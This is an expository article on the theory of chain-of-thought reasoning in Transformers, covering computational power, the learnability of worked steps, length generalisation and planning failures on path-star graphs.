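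(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise. Attention can therefore pick out the earlier tokens with the same head position, and a further term in the score makes it choose the latest one.

The proof works only for an idealised Transformer. The dot product for cells 100 and 101 falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻⁹, a difference too small for 32-bit floating-point numbers to represent near 1. Precision therefore has to grow with the length of the computation, and attention has to ignore every score below the highest, however close. The proof also requires a non-standard mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and a non-standard learned linear map before each normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax attention is enough to simulate any Turing machine, so Transformers don't need idealised attention to have this power.

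Li and colleagues use a different construction that needs only a fixed number of bits for each value. Their Transformer writes the output of one logic gate per token, and its position vectors contain the wiring of the circuit. The position vectors must therefore change with the input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal need only one set of weights per Turing machine for all lengths.

In both cases, theorists choose the weights by hand, and training may not find them. Real context windows are also finite. At one token per step, a 256,000-token window would hold at most 256,000 steps of a Turing machine, and a laptop runs that many simple instructions in a fraction of a millisecond.

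### One long chain or many short ones

Developers can also use the same number of tokens on many short chains, then take a majority vote or pick the best chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a graph problem. The model receives a list of edges, a starting node and two target nodes, and must identify which target is connected to the starting node.

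One chain of polynomial length is provably enough for this problem, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that TC0 does not contain every problem a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. Each short chain is a TC0 computation, and so is counting the votes, so the whole procedure stays within TC0 and is too weak under that assumption.

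This shows that the number of short chains must grow faster than any power of n, though not necessarily exponentially. To prove the exponential gap in the paper's subtitle, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model of computation in which a chain starts at one node and can only look up the neighbours of nodes it has already found. The graph is a row of d junctions, each joined to the next by a short route of length l and a long route of length 2l. When d is large, a chain with slightly more than 2ld lookups almost always finds the right target. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld lookups, a chain's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d because it has to guess right at too many junctions. This happens even though 1.5ld is more than the length of the shortest path. Nobody has proved that Transformers obey the limits of this simplified model.

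Small trained Transformers behaved much as it predicts. The researchers trained four-layer networks on graphs with dead ends, using three kinds of example chains and the same total number of training tokens for each. Some chains gave only the shortest path to the target, others gave a path that might include detours, and the longest recorded a complete search, including the dead ends. On graphs of depth five, the networks trained on complete searches found a valid path every time. Those trained on paths that might include detours succeeded in 11.16 per cent of cases, and those trained on shortest paths in none.

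The networks trained on shortest paths could not look far enough ahead to tell the routes apart, so they chose almost at random. At depth d, the chance of picking the shortest route at random is 1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)), which is 1 in 768 at depth five and 1 in 786,432 at depth ten. When the researchers sampled many chains on smaller graphs and accepted any that reached a target, the success rate closely followed this formula. At depth five, sampling about 2,300 chains would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one is right.

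Three existing reasoning models with 32 billion weights showed a similar pattern on a smaller graph. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they first described their approach. Beyond a certain length, using tokens for more chains helped more than using them for longer chains. Long chains also have an advantage only on problems where each step depends on the one before. Voting works well when each attempt can reach the answer alone and the mistakes differ, as in the chess experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

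### Pauses, loops and hidden vectors

In a 2022 experiment, which Li and colleagues discuss, Jason Wei and colleagues tested whether written steps help only because they provide more computation. They prompted a model to write a row of dots, as many as the tokens it would need to solve the problem. It did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots, like the pause tokens that some developers add to the input, carry no result back to the first layer. Because they are known in advance, the model can process them all at once, so the longest chain of dependent steps is still limited by the number of layers. Pause tokens can provide extra working space for parallel computation, but even with polynomially many of them, a network with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0.

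Looped Transformers do add serial steps. They run the same layers repeatedly over the whole text, using the vectors from one run as the input to the next. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") keeps the token-by-token procedure but feeds back the final vector instead of a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) classifies both methods as latent thought because the intermediate results never appear as text.

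A hidden vector can hold many results, whereas a token conveys one choice from the vocabulary. Combining 1,024 permutations in pairs, for example, takes 1,023 operations in ten rounds. Xu and Sato prove that a written chain can do such a computation in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations. Latent thought needs steps proportional only to the number of rounds, because it can do all the operations of a round at once, but the network has to grow with the size of the computation.

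The general result uses the classes TCᵏ, defined like TC0 but with depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ. With (log n)ᵏ steps, latent thought can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, provided the size of its vectors may grow as a power of n and its precision as log n. A written chain of the same length stays within TCᵏ⁻¹, because it splits into (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks of log n tokens, and a constant-depth circuit can replace each block by trying every possibility. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, latent thought is strictly more powerful for the same number of steps.

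Comparing loops with written tokens by counting steps favours loops in one respect, because each loop recomputes every position, while writing a token requires new computation at only one. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a token still take a similar amount of time, since current hardware handles the parallel work of a loop efficiently and spends much of its time fetching stored data when it writes tokens.

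Written chains have an advantage when randomness helps. One can estimate the area of a lake on a map by choosing random points and counting how many land in the water. Similar methods can estimate how many solutions some problems have when an exact count would take far too long. A model that samples its tokens can run such methods because it makes random choices, whereas the latent models in the comparison are deterministic. Xu and Sato show that, for some probability distributions, a written chain can draw approximate samples but deterministic latent thought can't. This advantage comes from the random draws rather than the use of words, so the theorem does not apply to a latent model with its own source of random numbers.

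Written steps are also easier to train with next-token prediction. A worked solution in the training text supplies a correct token for every step, so teacher forcing can train all the steps in parallel. No text contains the correct hidden vectors, so a model that reasons in hidden vectors has to learn its intermediate results some other way.

### A single neuron in a loop

How much of this power comes from the Transformer, and how much from the loop? An answer appeared in October 2026, when Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the whole Transformer with one artificial neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the most recent bits, and writes 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise:

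next bit = 1 if w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_d b_d ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Here b₁ is the latest bit, b₂ the one before it, and so on. Such a neuron can't determine whether exactly one of two bits is 1 if it is applied only once. But it can simulate any circuit of threshold gates if it is applied repeatedly, with each new bit appended to the input. For a circuit with s gates and n inputs, the number of steps is proportional to s² and the number of weights to ns + s².

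The neuron writes the output of each gate at a scheduled time. If it writes gate 1's output at time 1 and gate 3's at time 5, it must read gate 1's output from four places back to compute gate 3, so the weight w₄ must equal the strength of the connection between them. But the neuron uses the same weights at every step. If it wrote the outputs at times 1, 2, 3 and 4, the connections from gate 1 to gate 2 and from gate 2 to gate 3 would both need w₁, which couldn't match both if their strengths differed. The times 1, 2, 5 and 7 avoid this because the gaps between pairs of them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, all different. Mathematicians call such a set a Sidon set. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán showed in 1941 how to construct one with s members whose largest member is only about s², which gives the number of steps in the theorem.

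Polynomial-size threshold circuits can carry out any polynomial-time computation, so a single neuron in a loop can too. A model that can read its own output therefore does not need attention, multiple layers or hidden vectors for general computation.

However, the neuron's input must first be recoded with suitable spacing, and the neuron needs more weights for longer inputs and longer computations. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it would need about a million weights and a million written bits to simulate a Turing machine that runs for 1,000 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's Transformer simulates the same machine by writing about 1,000 tokens, and it uses the same weights for inputs of every length. The difference comes from attention, which can find an earlier token by its content, wherever it is, while the neuron can only look back a fixed distance.

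Magen and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can find suitable weights for the neuron if every training example includes all the intermediate bits. If examples give only inputs and final answers, no efficient algorithm can learn all such neurons, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography relies).

One experiment tested learning from complete records on image classification. The researchers trained an ordinary network that classified 72.15 per cent of test images correctly, then recorded all its internal activations on 4,000 images. A single neuron trained on these records, with a slightly different output rule for the final scores, gave the same answer as the original network on 99.5 per cent of test images. The records contained every intermediate value in a format designed for the neuron, whereas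 people who write out solutions in ordinary text skip many steps.

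## Does gradient descent find procedures that work on longer problems?

If the training data contain only questions and answers, gradient descent can fail on a problem that a one-layer Transformer could solve. The standard example is a harder version of the parity problem. Someone secretly picks some positions in a string of n bits, and the label records whether those positions contain an even or an odd number of ones. The learner must work out the chosen positions from many labeled strings. A single layer with the right weights could compute the label by attending only to the chosen positions and using the same counting method as for ordinary parity.

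### Why a nearly correct solution earns nothing

Suppose the correct answer is the parity of the bits at positions 1, 2 and 3, and a network has found only positions 1 and 2. It is right when position 3 holds a 0 and wrong when it holds a 1. In random strings these are equally likely, so the network scores 50 per cent, no better than chance. Every wrong set of positions gets the same score, whether it differs from the right one in one position or in fifty, so the loss doesn't show whether the network is getting closer.

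The gradient is almost as uninformative. The only part of it that depends on the labels is an average, over all strings, of the label (written as +1 or −1) times some function g of the string. This average measures how strongly g correlates with the secret parity. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of g's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most the average of g². For n = 100, the typical correlation is therefore at most about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, relative to the size of g. An estimate from a million examples has a random error of about 10⁻³, which is far larger than the correlation.

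*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) cites proofs that variants of gradient descent need at least on the order of 2ⁿ steps to learn whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even, where n is the length of the input. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps. Slightly more than 100 examples usually contain enough information to find the positions, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 and a program can solve the equations together. The problem is also manageable if few positions count, since there are only 161,700 ways to choose three out of 100. Gradient descent fails when many positions count because it would have to get many of them right at once before the loss fell at all.

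### What worked steps change

Now suppose that the training text contains some intermediate results. If the parity depends on seven positions, these can be the three binary digits of the number of ones. The first token is 1 if there are at least four ones, and in that case 4 is subtracted from the count. The second token is 1 if at least 2 remain, and in that case 2 is subtracted as well. The third token is what remains, either 0 or 1, which is the parity. For five ones, the tokens are 1, 0, 1.

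Partial solutions now improve the network's predictions. A network that uses only one of the seven positions predicts the first token correctly for 66 per cent of random strings. With three positions it can reach 75 per cent, and with five 84 per cent. Each token is computed by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, and simple algorithms can learn such functions efficiently. The number of tokens grows only with log n, so seven tokens are enough for 100 positions. Malach credits Noam Wies and colleagues with a similar result from 2022 that used a number of tokens proportional to n.

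Fewer tokens can make each one harder to learn. Malach shows this with chains in which every token is the parity of at most k earlier bits. If all 100 positions count, the trade-off looks like this:

| Bits combined in each token | Tokens needed | Possible choices of bits for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | about 5,000 |
| 4 | 33 | about 4 million |
| 10 | 11 | about 2 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 1 | about 10³⁰ |

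The last row is the original problem, with only the answer to learn from. The difficulty of learning each step grows exponentially with the number of bits it combines, so skipping steps makes a solution disproportionately harder to learn.

The same approach works for many problems besides parity. Malach proves that a linear next-token predictor can learn any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, given a suitable set of worked examples. But errors add up over the steps, so guaranteeing that at most 5 per cent of 1,000-step chains are wrong requires an error rate of one in 20,000 at each step.

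Malach trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention on 75 per cent of all pairs of four-digit numbers, with the long multiplication written out. It got 96.9 per cent of 1,000 held-out products exactly right. GPT-3.5, which had no comparable training, got 1.2 per cent of them right. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from how they are trained rather than from their architecture. He adds that if some program has general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data.

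That conclusion has three limits. The proof generates its data by running the program, so whoever writes the examples must already have the procedure. The theory also gives the predictor separate weights for each position in the chain, so it has no trained weights for steps beyond the longest chain in its data. The multiplication experiment padded all the numbers to a fixed length, so it never gave the network a longer problem.

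A Transformer uses the same weights at every step, which should help. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, show that reusing one rule at every step can make the number of examples needed independent of the length of the chain. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, work out that number almost exactly for Transformers. Let L be the number of layers, W the number of weights, T the length of the input and T′ the length of the chain. To get at most a fraction ε of final answers wrong, the network needs a number of worked examples roughly proportional to

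L · W · log((T + T′)W) / ε

The length affects the required number of examples only through a logarithm. For a network with 6 layers and 25 million weights, going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises that number by 29 per cent. Even at the shorter length, the formula gives a number in the billions, ignoring constants, because it has to cover the hardest task such a network could represent.

Teacher forcing reaches this bound if it means choosing any network that predicts every token of every training chain correctly. Yang and colleagues also prove that no other way of learning from the same chains needs substantially fewer examples in the worst case, because the intermediate tokens can be useless as evidence. In their construction, the model writes out a large table that is the same whatever the right answers are, and only the last token depends on what the learner has to find out.

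The result is about the number of examples. It doesn't address how to find a network that fits them, which is what made parity hard. It also assumes that attention goes only to the positions with the highest score. For softmax attention, the best upper bound Yang and colleagues know of grows as a power of the length instead of its logarithm.

Written steps can also help when the training data never show the beginning and end of a chain together. Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman argued in 2023 that this is why chain of thought works on data in which each text covers only a few closely related things. For example, some news reports might say whether it rained in the hills and whether the river rose, and others whether the river rose and whether the road flooded. No report mentions both the rain and the road. Suppose that the river rises on 90 per cent of days with rain and 10 per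 cent of days without, that the road floods on 90 per cent of days when the river rises and 10 per cent of other days, and that rain affects the road only through the river. After rain, the road then floods with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that predicts the road's state directly from the rain has seen no example of that pair and may fall back on how often the road floods overall. If it first writes down what the river did, it can use two relations it has learned, which gives 0.82 provided that the mention of rain doesn't disturb the step from river to road. If the reports had covered all three events, the model could have learned the answer directly.

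### Programs that only count

The learning guarantees above apply to new problems of the same lengths as those in training. Length generalisation means that a learned procedure also works on longer problems. The best current theory of it uses a small programming language called C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024.

A C-RASP program can check the token at a position, count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". An extended version can also look back by a fixed number of positions and use repeating patterns in the position numbers. For instance, a program can decide whether a text has more a's than b's by counting both letters and comparing the counts, and the same program works for a text of any length. No such program can compute parity, because a fixed list of comparisons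 can't separate even from odd for every possible count.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes C-RASP as highly predictive in earlier experiments, where Transformers tended to handle longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on tasks that don't.

A theorem about an idealised learner supports this pattern. The learner selects from networks of limited precision in which the effect of position depends only on the distance between two tokens and is zero beyond some distance. It selects a network that is right on every example up to length n, with a bias towards simple ones. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for large enough n the selected network is also right on longer inputs, however fast the test length grows with n.

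### A barrier for chains of thought

Kraus and colleagues apply this theory to models that write out their steps. They prove that any yes-or-no problem a C-RASP program can solve with a chain of thought is in TC0, the class that contains everything a Transformer can do in a single pass. The steps therefore help less here than one would expect, given how much they add to what a Transformer can compute.

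This is because a C-RASP program uses the input only through a fixed number of counts, taken at its last few positions, so those counts determine the whole chain. If the input has N tokens and the program takes c counts, each count is at most N, and there are at most (N + 1)^c possible combinations, which is polynomial in N. A TC0 circuit can therefore compute the counts and use a table to look up the answer at the end of the chain. The length of the chain makes no difference, because further tokens can't recover details of the input that the counts leave out.

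Merrill and Sabharwal's Transformer escapes this limit because it can find one particular token anywhere in the text. Two operations of that kind, copying long strings with repetitions and finding the most recent of several matching entries, don't carry over reliably to longer inputs. So a few layers are enough to track five objects in writing, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a network trained on short series will manage longer ones. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the idealised learner must fail when the test length grows at some rates, though it might still succeed on series that are, for example, twice as long.

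For problems inside TC0, the format of the chain decides whether the guarantee applies. The obvious way to write out parity is to give the running result after every bit, which for 1101 is odd, even, even, odd. To write the next entry, the network has to find the matching bit in the input, and this becomes harder as the input grows. The program that Kraus and colleagues propose only counts. It starts with E for even and then alternates between O for odd and E until it has written one more letter than the input has ones. The input 1101 has three ones:

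| Letters written so far | Test | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing written yet | E |
| 1 | 1 ≤ 3 | O |
| 2 | 2 ≤ 3 | E |
| 3 | 3 ≤ 3 | O |
| 4 | 4 = 3 + 1 | separator |

After the separator, the program copies the last letter, O, as the answer and stops. It never needs the position of any particular 1 in the input.

### Markers and records of change

Kraus and colleagues overcome the barrier for harder problems by letting the vocabulary grow with the problem. Each cell of a Turing machine's tape gets a unique token as its marker. To retrieve a cell's content, the model looks for entries with that cell's marker, wherever they are.

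The model still has to know which entry for that cell is the latest. The solution is to record changes instead of values. Suppose that cell 7 starts with the symbol a, and the chain records the changes a to b, b to a, and a to b. For each symbol, the model takes 1 if the cell started with it, adds the number of changes into it and subtracts the number of changes out of it:

a: 1 + 1 − 2 = 0

b: 0 + 2 − 1 = 1

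The cell now contains b. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so counting is enough. Each step of the machine takes four tokens: its state, the marker of the current cell, a separator and the change.

With this format, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. It only has to learn whether two markers are the same or adjacent, not what each marker means. Training still has to include the markers that longer problems will need, so each training example starts its numbering at a random point. A real model has a fixed vocabulary, but its context window is also fixed, and Kraus and colleagues calculate that markers for half the positions in the window would be enough. They also cite a 2026 proof by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues of a similar result, which doesn't need a growing vocabulary but relies on a special way of encoding positions that no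 language model has used in training.

To test the formats, Kraus and colleagues trained small Transformers with 25 million weights on problems up to length 30 and tested them at up to twice that length. On parity, networks that wrote the counting format still worked at double the training length, while those that wrote the running result failed. Markers helped considerably in evaluating logical formulas. In tracking five objects, networks with markers worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and those that also recorded changes did better.

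In a simpler version of the tracking task, the researchers looked for the first mistake in each chain. Markers mostly prevented the networks from copying the wrong item. On long problems, the remaining errors were mainly incorrect state updates, which stayed rare when the chain recorded changes. Both results fit the theory's account of these errors.

However, the scores show what is possible rather than what usually happens, because the researchers reported the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by their performance on longer problems. When they trained on tracking problems of up to length 50, only one run generalised, and it used both markers and changes. The researchers suspect that these networks needed more training. In the task with logical formulas, the markers also numbered the parts in the order of evaluation and pointed to the parts that each operator needed, so much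 of the parsing was already done in the input.

### A proof about gradient descent itself

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, November 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer Transformer a task that is outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ, and that the learned procedure works on longer problems. This result seems to contradict the barrier.

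The problems consist of statements such as "b is a after action g", where each variable has a value and each action turns one value into another. The model writes the value of every variable in turn. At each step, it has to find the statement with the next action and the value it has just written. The attention layer finds both, and the feed-forward part applies the action to the value.

How far this generalises depends on the type of action. In the first type, exactly one action leads from any given value to any other, as when turning a dial. For these actions, a network trained on problems with one and two steps solves problems with up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The second type consists of all permutations of the values, as when someone follows one object through a series of swaps. This is the task outside TC0, and the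 proof guarantees only that the network solves problems up to twice as long as those it was trained on.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply attention focuses on the right statements. Of the 120 permutations of five values, 24 turn one given value into another given value. Attention to a wrong statement therefore often leads to the right answer, and the loss can approach zero while attention is still somewhat spread out. In a longer problem, attention is spread over more irrelevant statements, and the weight on the right one falls too low.

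This can't fully explain their experiments, though. They compared permutations of five values with a dial of six, and a random statement has the right effect only slightly more often for the permutations (one case in five) than for the dial (one in six). The proof also shows that the feed-forward part learns permutations in a less balanced way, which makes it harder for attention to stay evenly divided between the action and the current value.

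Self-training can extend the guarantee for permutations to longer problems. A network that has learned problems of one length writes out solutions to problems twice as long, trains on them, then repeats the process. In the experiments, a network trained on five-step dial problems was almost perfect at 160 steps, but one trained on five-step permutation problems was not. After three rounds of self-training, at 10, 20 and 40 steps, the permutation network also succeeded at 160 steps. These tests counted a chain as correct only if every step was right.

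The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about the vocabulary and prove different kinds of generalisation:

| Result | Learner | Vocabulary | What carries over to longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus and colleagues, barrier | idealised | fixed | only tasks in TC0, if the test length may grow at any rate |
| Kraus and colleagues, remedy | idealised | grows with the problem | everything that a Turing machine can compute |
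| Huang and colleagues, dial | gradient descent | grows with the problem | from two steps to about d^c |
| Huang and colleagues, permutations | gradient descent with self-training | grows with the problem | twice the length, in each round |

The vocabulary matters most. In Huang and colleagues' problems, each variable has a unique name, so names serve the same purpose as markers. With 1,000 names, no problem can have more than 999 steps. Each round of self-training also adds longer problems to the training data, so the network never has to generalize from short examples to arbitrarily long ones.

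### How far the theory is from real training

Both learning models are highly simplified. The idealised learner doesn't use gradient descent, and it fits every possible example up to a given length perfectly. Kraus and colleagues say it is an open question how gradient descent could reliably reach the same result, and their unstable runs on the tracking task suggest that it often doesn't.

Huang and colleagues analyse gradient descent, but for a one-layer network without positional information. They train the feed-forward part first, then the attention part, and let only two of the 25 blocks in the attention matrix change. The network also produces all five tokens of each statement at once. Their experiments are closer to normal practice because they use a standard optimiser and let the network generate its own chains, but they still use a one-layer network and one artificial task.

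Ordinary text has some of the features the theory requires. Line numbers, step numbers and variable names can act as markers, but few people write down both the old and the new value whenever something changes. Kraus and colleagues tested whether such formats help existing language models without further training. They gave three open models (with 7, 24 and 70 billion weights) five worked examples in the prompt and used ordinary numbers as markers. On logical formulas and on tracking five objects, the markers generally improved accuracy, and the gains grew with problem length. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any steps. All three did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the longest logic and tracking problems had a length of only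 30.

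## Does next-token training stop a model from learning to plan?

Planning here means choosing an early token because of what has to come later. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that models which write one token at a time are bad at this because their errors compound. Suppose each token is wrong with probability ε when everything before it is right. An answer of n tokens is then free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 per cent, that probability is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 for an answer of 200 tokens, and about 1 in 23,000 for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

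The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster in the harder problems. For example, if each answer is 200 tokens long, an average error rate of 1 per cent could mean that one answer in ten contains 20 errors and the other nine contain none. The probability that an answer contains any error would then be 0.1. The formula also assumes that only one answer is right, although most texts allow many wordings.

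Errors can also be corrected. Suppose a program checks the answer after every ten tokens and has the model rewrite any stretch with a mistake. If each token is right with a probability of 0.99, each stretch is right with a probability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, so the model needs to write about 221 tokens on average to complete a correct 200-token answer. If the program could check only finished answers, the model would need about 1,500. This method works only where something can recognise a mistake, which is easier in arithmetic than in an essay.

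None of this addresses Bachmann and Nagarajan's deeper objection that teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. They support it with a simple problem on which the trained model gets the first step wrong.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a central node from which several separate paths of equal length lead outwards. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one of the paths. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the paths are 7 → 3 → 12 → 5 and 7 → 9 → 4 → 8 and the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 9, 4, 8.

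The problem is easy to solve backwards. The only edge into 8 comes from 4, and the only edge into 4 comes from 9, which is next to the centre. But someone who starts at the centre has to look to the end of each path before choosing the first step.

Teacher forcing gives the model another way to predict most of the answer, because the input at each position contains the true path so far:

| Token to predict | True token before it | Edges that start there |
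|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 7 → 3 and 7 → 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 → 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 → 8 |

For every token after the first choice, the model can ignore the goal, find the one edge that starts at the previous node, and copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues. More data doesn't help, because the rule is right on every example.

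Copying is easy to learn, so the model soon gives the later tokens probabilities close to 1, and their gradients almost vanish. The only remaining error is on the first choice, 9. To predict it, the model must trace the whole path back from the goal in a single forward pass. As with parity, a partly correct procedure doesn't reduce this error, here because a single wrong step leads to an arbitrary node. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000.

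The later tokens could have provided the missing guidance. To predict 4 without seeing 9, the model would have to find the node before the goal, which is the first step of the backward solution. Teacher forcing shows the model 9, so it doesn't need to learn that step.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this on a small Transformer and a Mamba model, both trained from scratch, and on a pretrained GPT-2 Large. For each shape of graph they generated 200,000 training examples, with node labels drawn at random from 100 numbers. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so the models never had to handle a longer problem. In a second version of the experiment, the models had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. The table gives the percentage of test paths that each model got completely right, first in the normal order and then in reverse:

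| Graph (nodes per path include the centre) | Guessing | Small Transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 49.8 / 99.7 | 48.9 / 99.9 | 48.5 / 98.5 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.1 / 99.8 | 49.2 / 99.9 | 48.7 / 96.2 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.1 / 100 | 19.4 / 99.6 | 20.2 / 99.1 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 8.1 / 99.8 | 10.3 / 99.8 | 9.3 / 99.5 |
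| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

In the normal order, accuracy was close to one divided by the number of paths, as if the models had picked a path at random. The exception was the graph with 20 paths, where all three models had trouble even with the training data. The models succeeded in reverse order, which shows that they could find and follow the edges.

Further tests support the explanation. Models given a random first node followed its path to the end in 96 to 100 per cent of cases (again excluding the graph with 20 paths), even if it led away from the goal. Models given the correct first node stayed accurate on paths of up to 40 nodes, so compounding errors played almost no part in the failures. Models trained to predict only the first node also failed, so the choice that the copying rule leaves to the model is hard to learn even on its own.

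The researchers also replaced the true path in the input with meaningless dummy tokens, so there was nothing to copy. GPT-2 Large then solved the graphs with five and ten paths almost perfectly, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal first. But it failed on paths of 20 nodes, and the models trained from scratch failed on nearly everything. Without the copying rule, most of these models couldn't fit the training data.

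Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same difficulty. A writer decides on a secret before writing the scenes that hide it, but a model can predict the revelation from those scenes and so may never learn that the secret shaped the scenes. They did not test this idea or very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation. The failure also concerns a model that must commit to its first step immediately. If each training example included the path written backwards before the answer, every step would be easy to learn, which fits Malach's results on worked solutions.

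### How fragile is the failure?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the task says little about next-token prediction because small changes make it learnable. He trained small eight-layer Transformers from scratch on 100 million examples, generating new graphs throughout so that the models couldn't memorise a fixed set. With the original form of the task, they still did no better than guessing, even on a graph of nine nodes. Each of the following changes was enough to make at least small graphs solvable:

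- hiding some of the true path in the input, or replacing parts of it with random nodes
- naming any node of the path as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing paths of different lengths
- training on graphs whose paths have side branches, then testing on ordinary path-star graphs
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order, ahead of every other node

Frydenlund argues that all these changes work by breaking the problem into smaller versions of itself. In the earlier example, if the goal is sometimes 9 or 4 instead of 8, the model can first learn to trace back no steps, then one, then two, because partial solutions now lower the loss. The model can still copy edges in most of these versions, so the copying rule alone doesn't explain the failure.

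In the fourth change, a different graph supplies the smaller problems. When a path has a side branch, the answer lists the branch first and then returns to the main path. The first node after the return isn't connected to the one just written, so copying fails there and the model has to work out which branch leads to the goal.

Part of the difficulty comes from the causal mask. In a shuffled list, the edge 9 → 4 may come before or after 4 → 8, and a Transformer needs a different way to link them in each case. When Frydenlund kept each path's edges in order, while still mixing them with edges from other paths, the original task became learnable on small graphs.

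He also questions whether planning is the hard part. In one version, the model first had to list each path's first node together with its last node, in a fixed order. This requires following every path to its end, but not choosing between paths. The models usually identified the first and last nodes but couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task.

These results refute the claim that teacher forcing can't teach a Transformer this task, although ranking future nodes changes the loss, so that method isn't strictly next-token prediction. But the results don't show that standard training handles planning well. Frydenlund tested graphs with two to five paths of 5 to 15 nodes, and every method became less successful as the graphs grew. When he varied the goal but otherwise kept close to the original set-up, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Ordinary text contains problems of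 many sizes, which should help, but experiments on artificial graphs can't establish whether it contains enough simple versions of a given hard problem.

### A graph stored in the weights

Models do much better when they have learned the graph in training than when it is given in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on one large path-star graph with fixed labels. Some training examples gave a node and one of its neighbours, together covering every edge. Others gave the last node of a path and asked for the whole path, but only for some of the paths. The test used the remaining paths, whose edges had appeared in training only one at a time.

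Both Transformers and Mamba models learned to choose the first node on paths of 6 to 10 steps in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100 per cent. They succeeded even when the path examples trained them only on the first node, which had been impossible to learn from a prompt.

This result is surprising if a model stores facts as a lookup table. In that picture, often called associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W records the edges. The score for node v after node u is

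Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

which is high only if an edge joins the two. To get from the end of a ten-step path back to its beginning, the model would have to perform one lookup after another, and gradient descent would again have to find the whole series at once.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the models store the graph differently. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves reflect the shape of the graph, and in the simplest case the score is just the dot product

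Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The vectors for nodes on the same path lie close together, even if the nodes never occurred in the same training example. To choose the first step, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most similar to the goal's, which replaces a ten-step search with a single comparison.

Training on single edges can reveal what is ten steps away because the strongest patterns in a graph's edges also describe its distant connections. Let A be a table with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of Aᵏ count the k-step routes between each pair of nodes. A pattern with strength λ in A has strength λᵏ in Aᵏ, so two patterns with strengths of 2 and 1 would have strengths of 1,024 and 1 after ten steps. A model that keeps mainly the strongest patterns therefore has a rough map of the whole graph. As in the experiments on plants and animals,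 broad structure emerges from a loss that only compares single tokens.

The researchers tested whether this structure matters by fixing the node vectors at their arbitrary starting values, and the models could no longer learn to choose the first step. They also trained models on the edges alone, with no path examples. The vectors still took on the shape of the graph, and after brief further training on some first steps, the models reached high accuracy on unseen paths.

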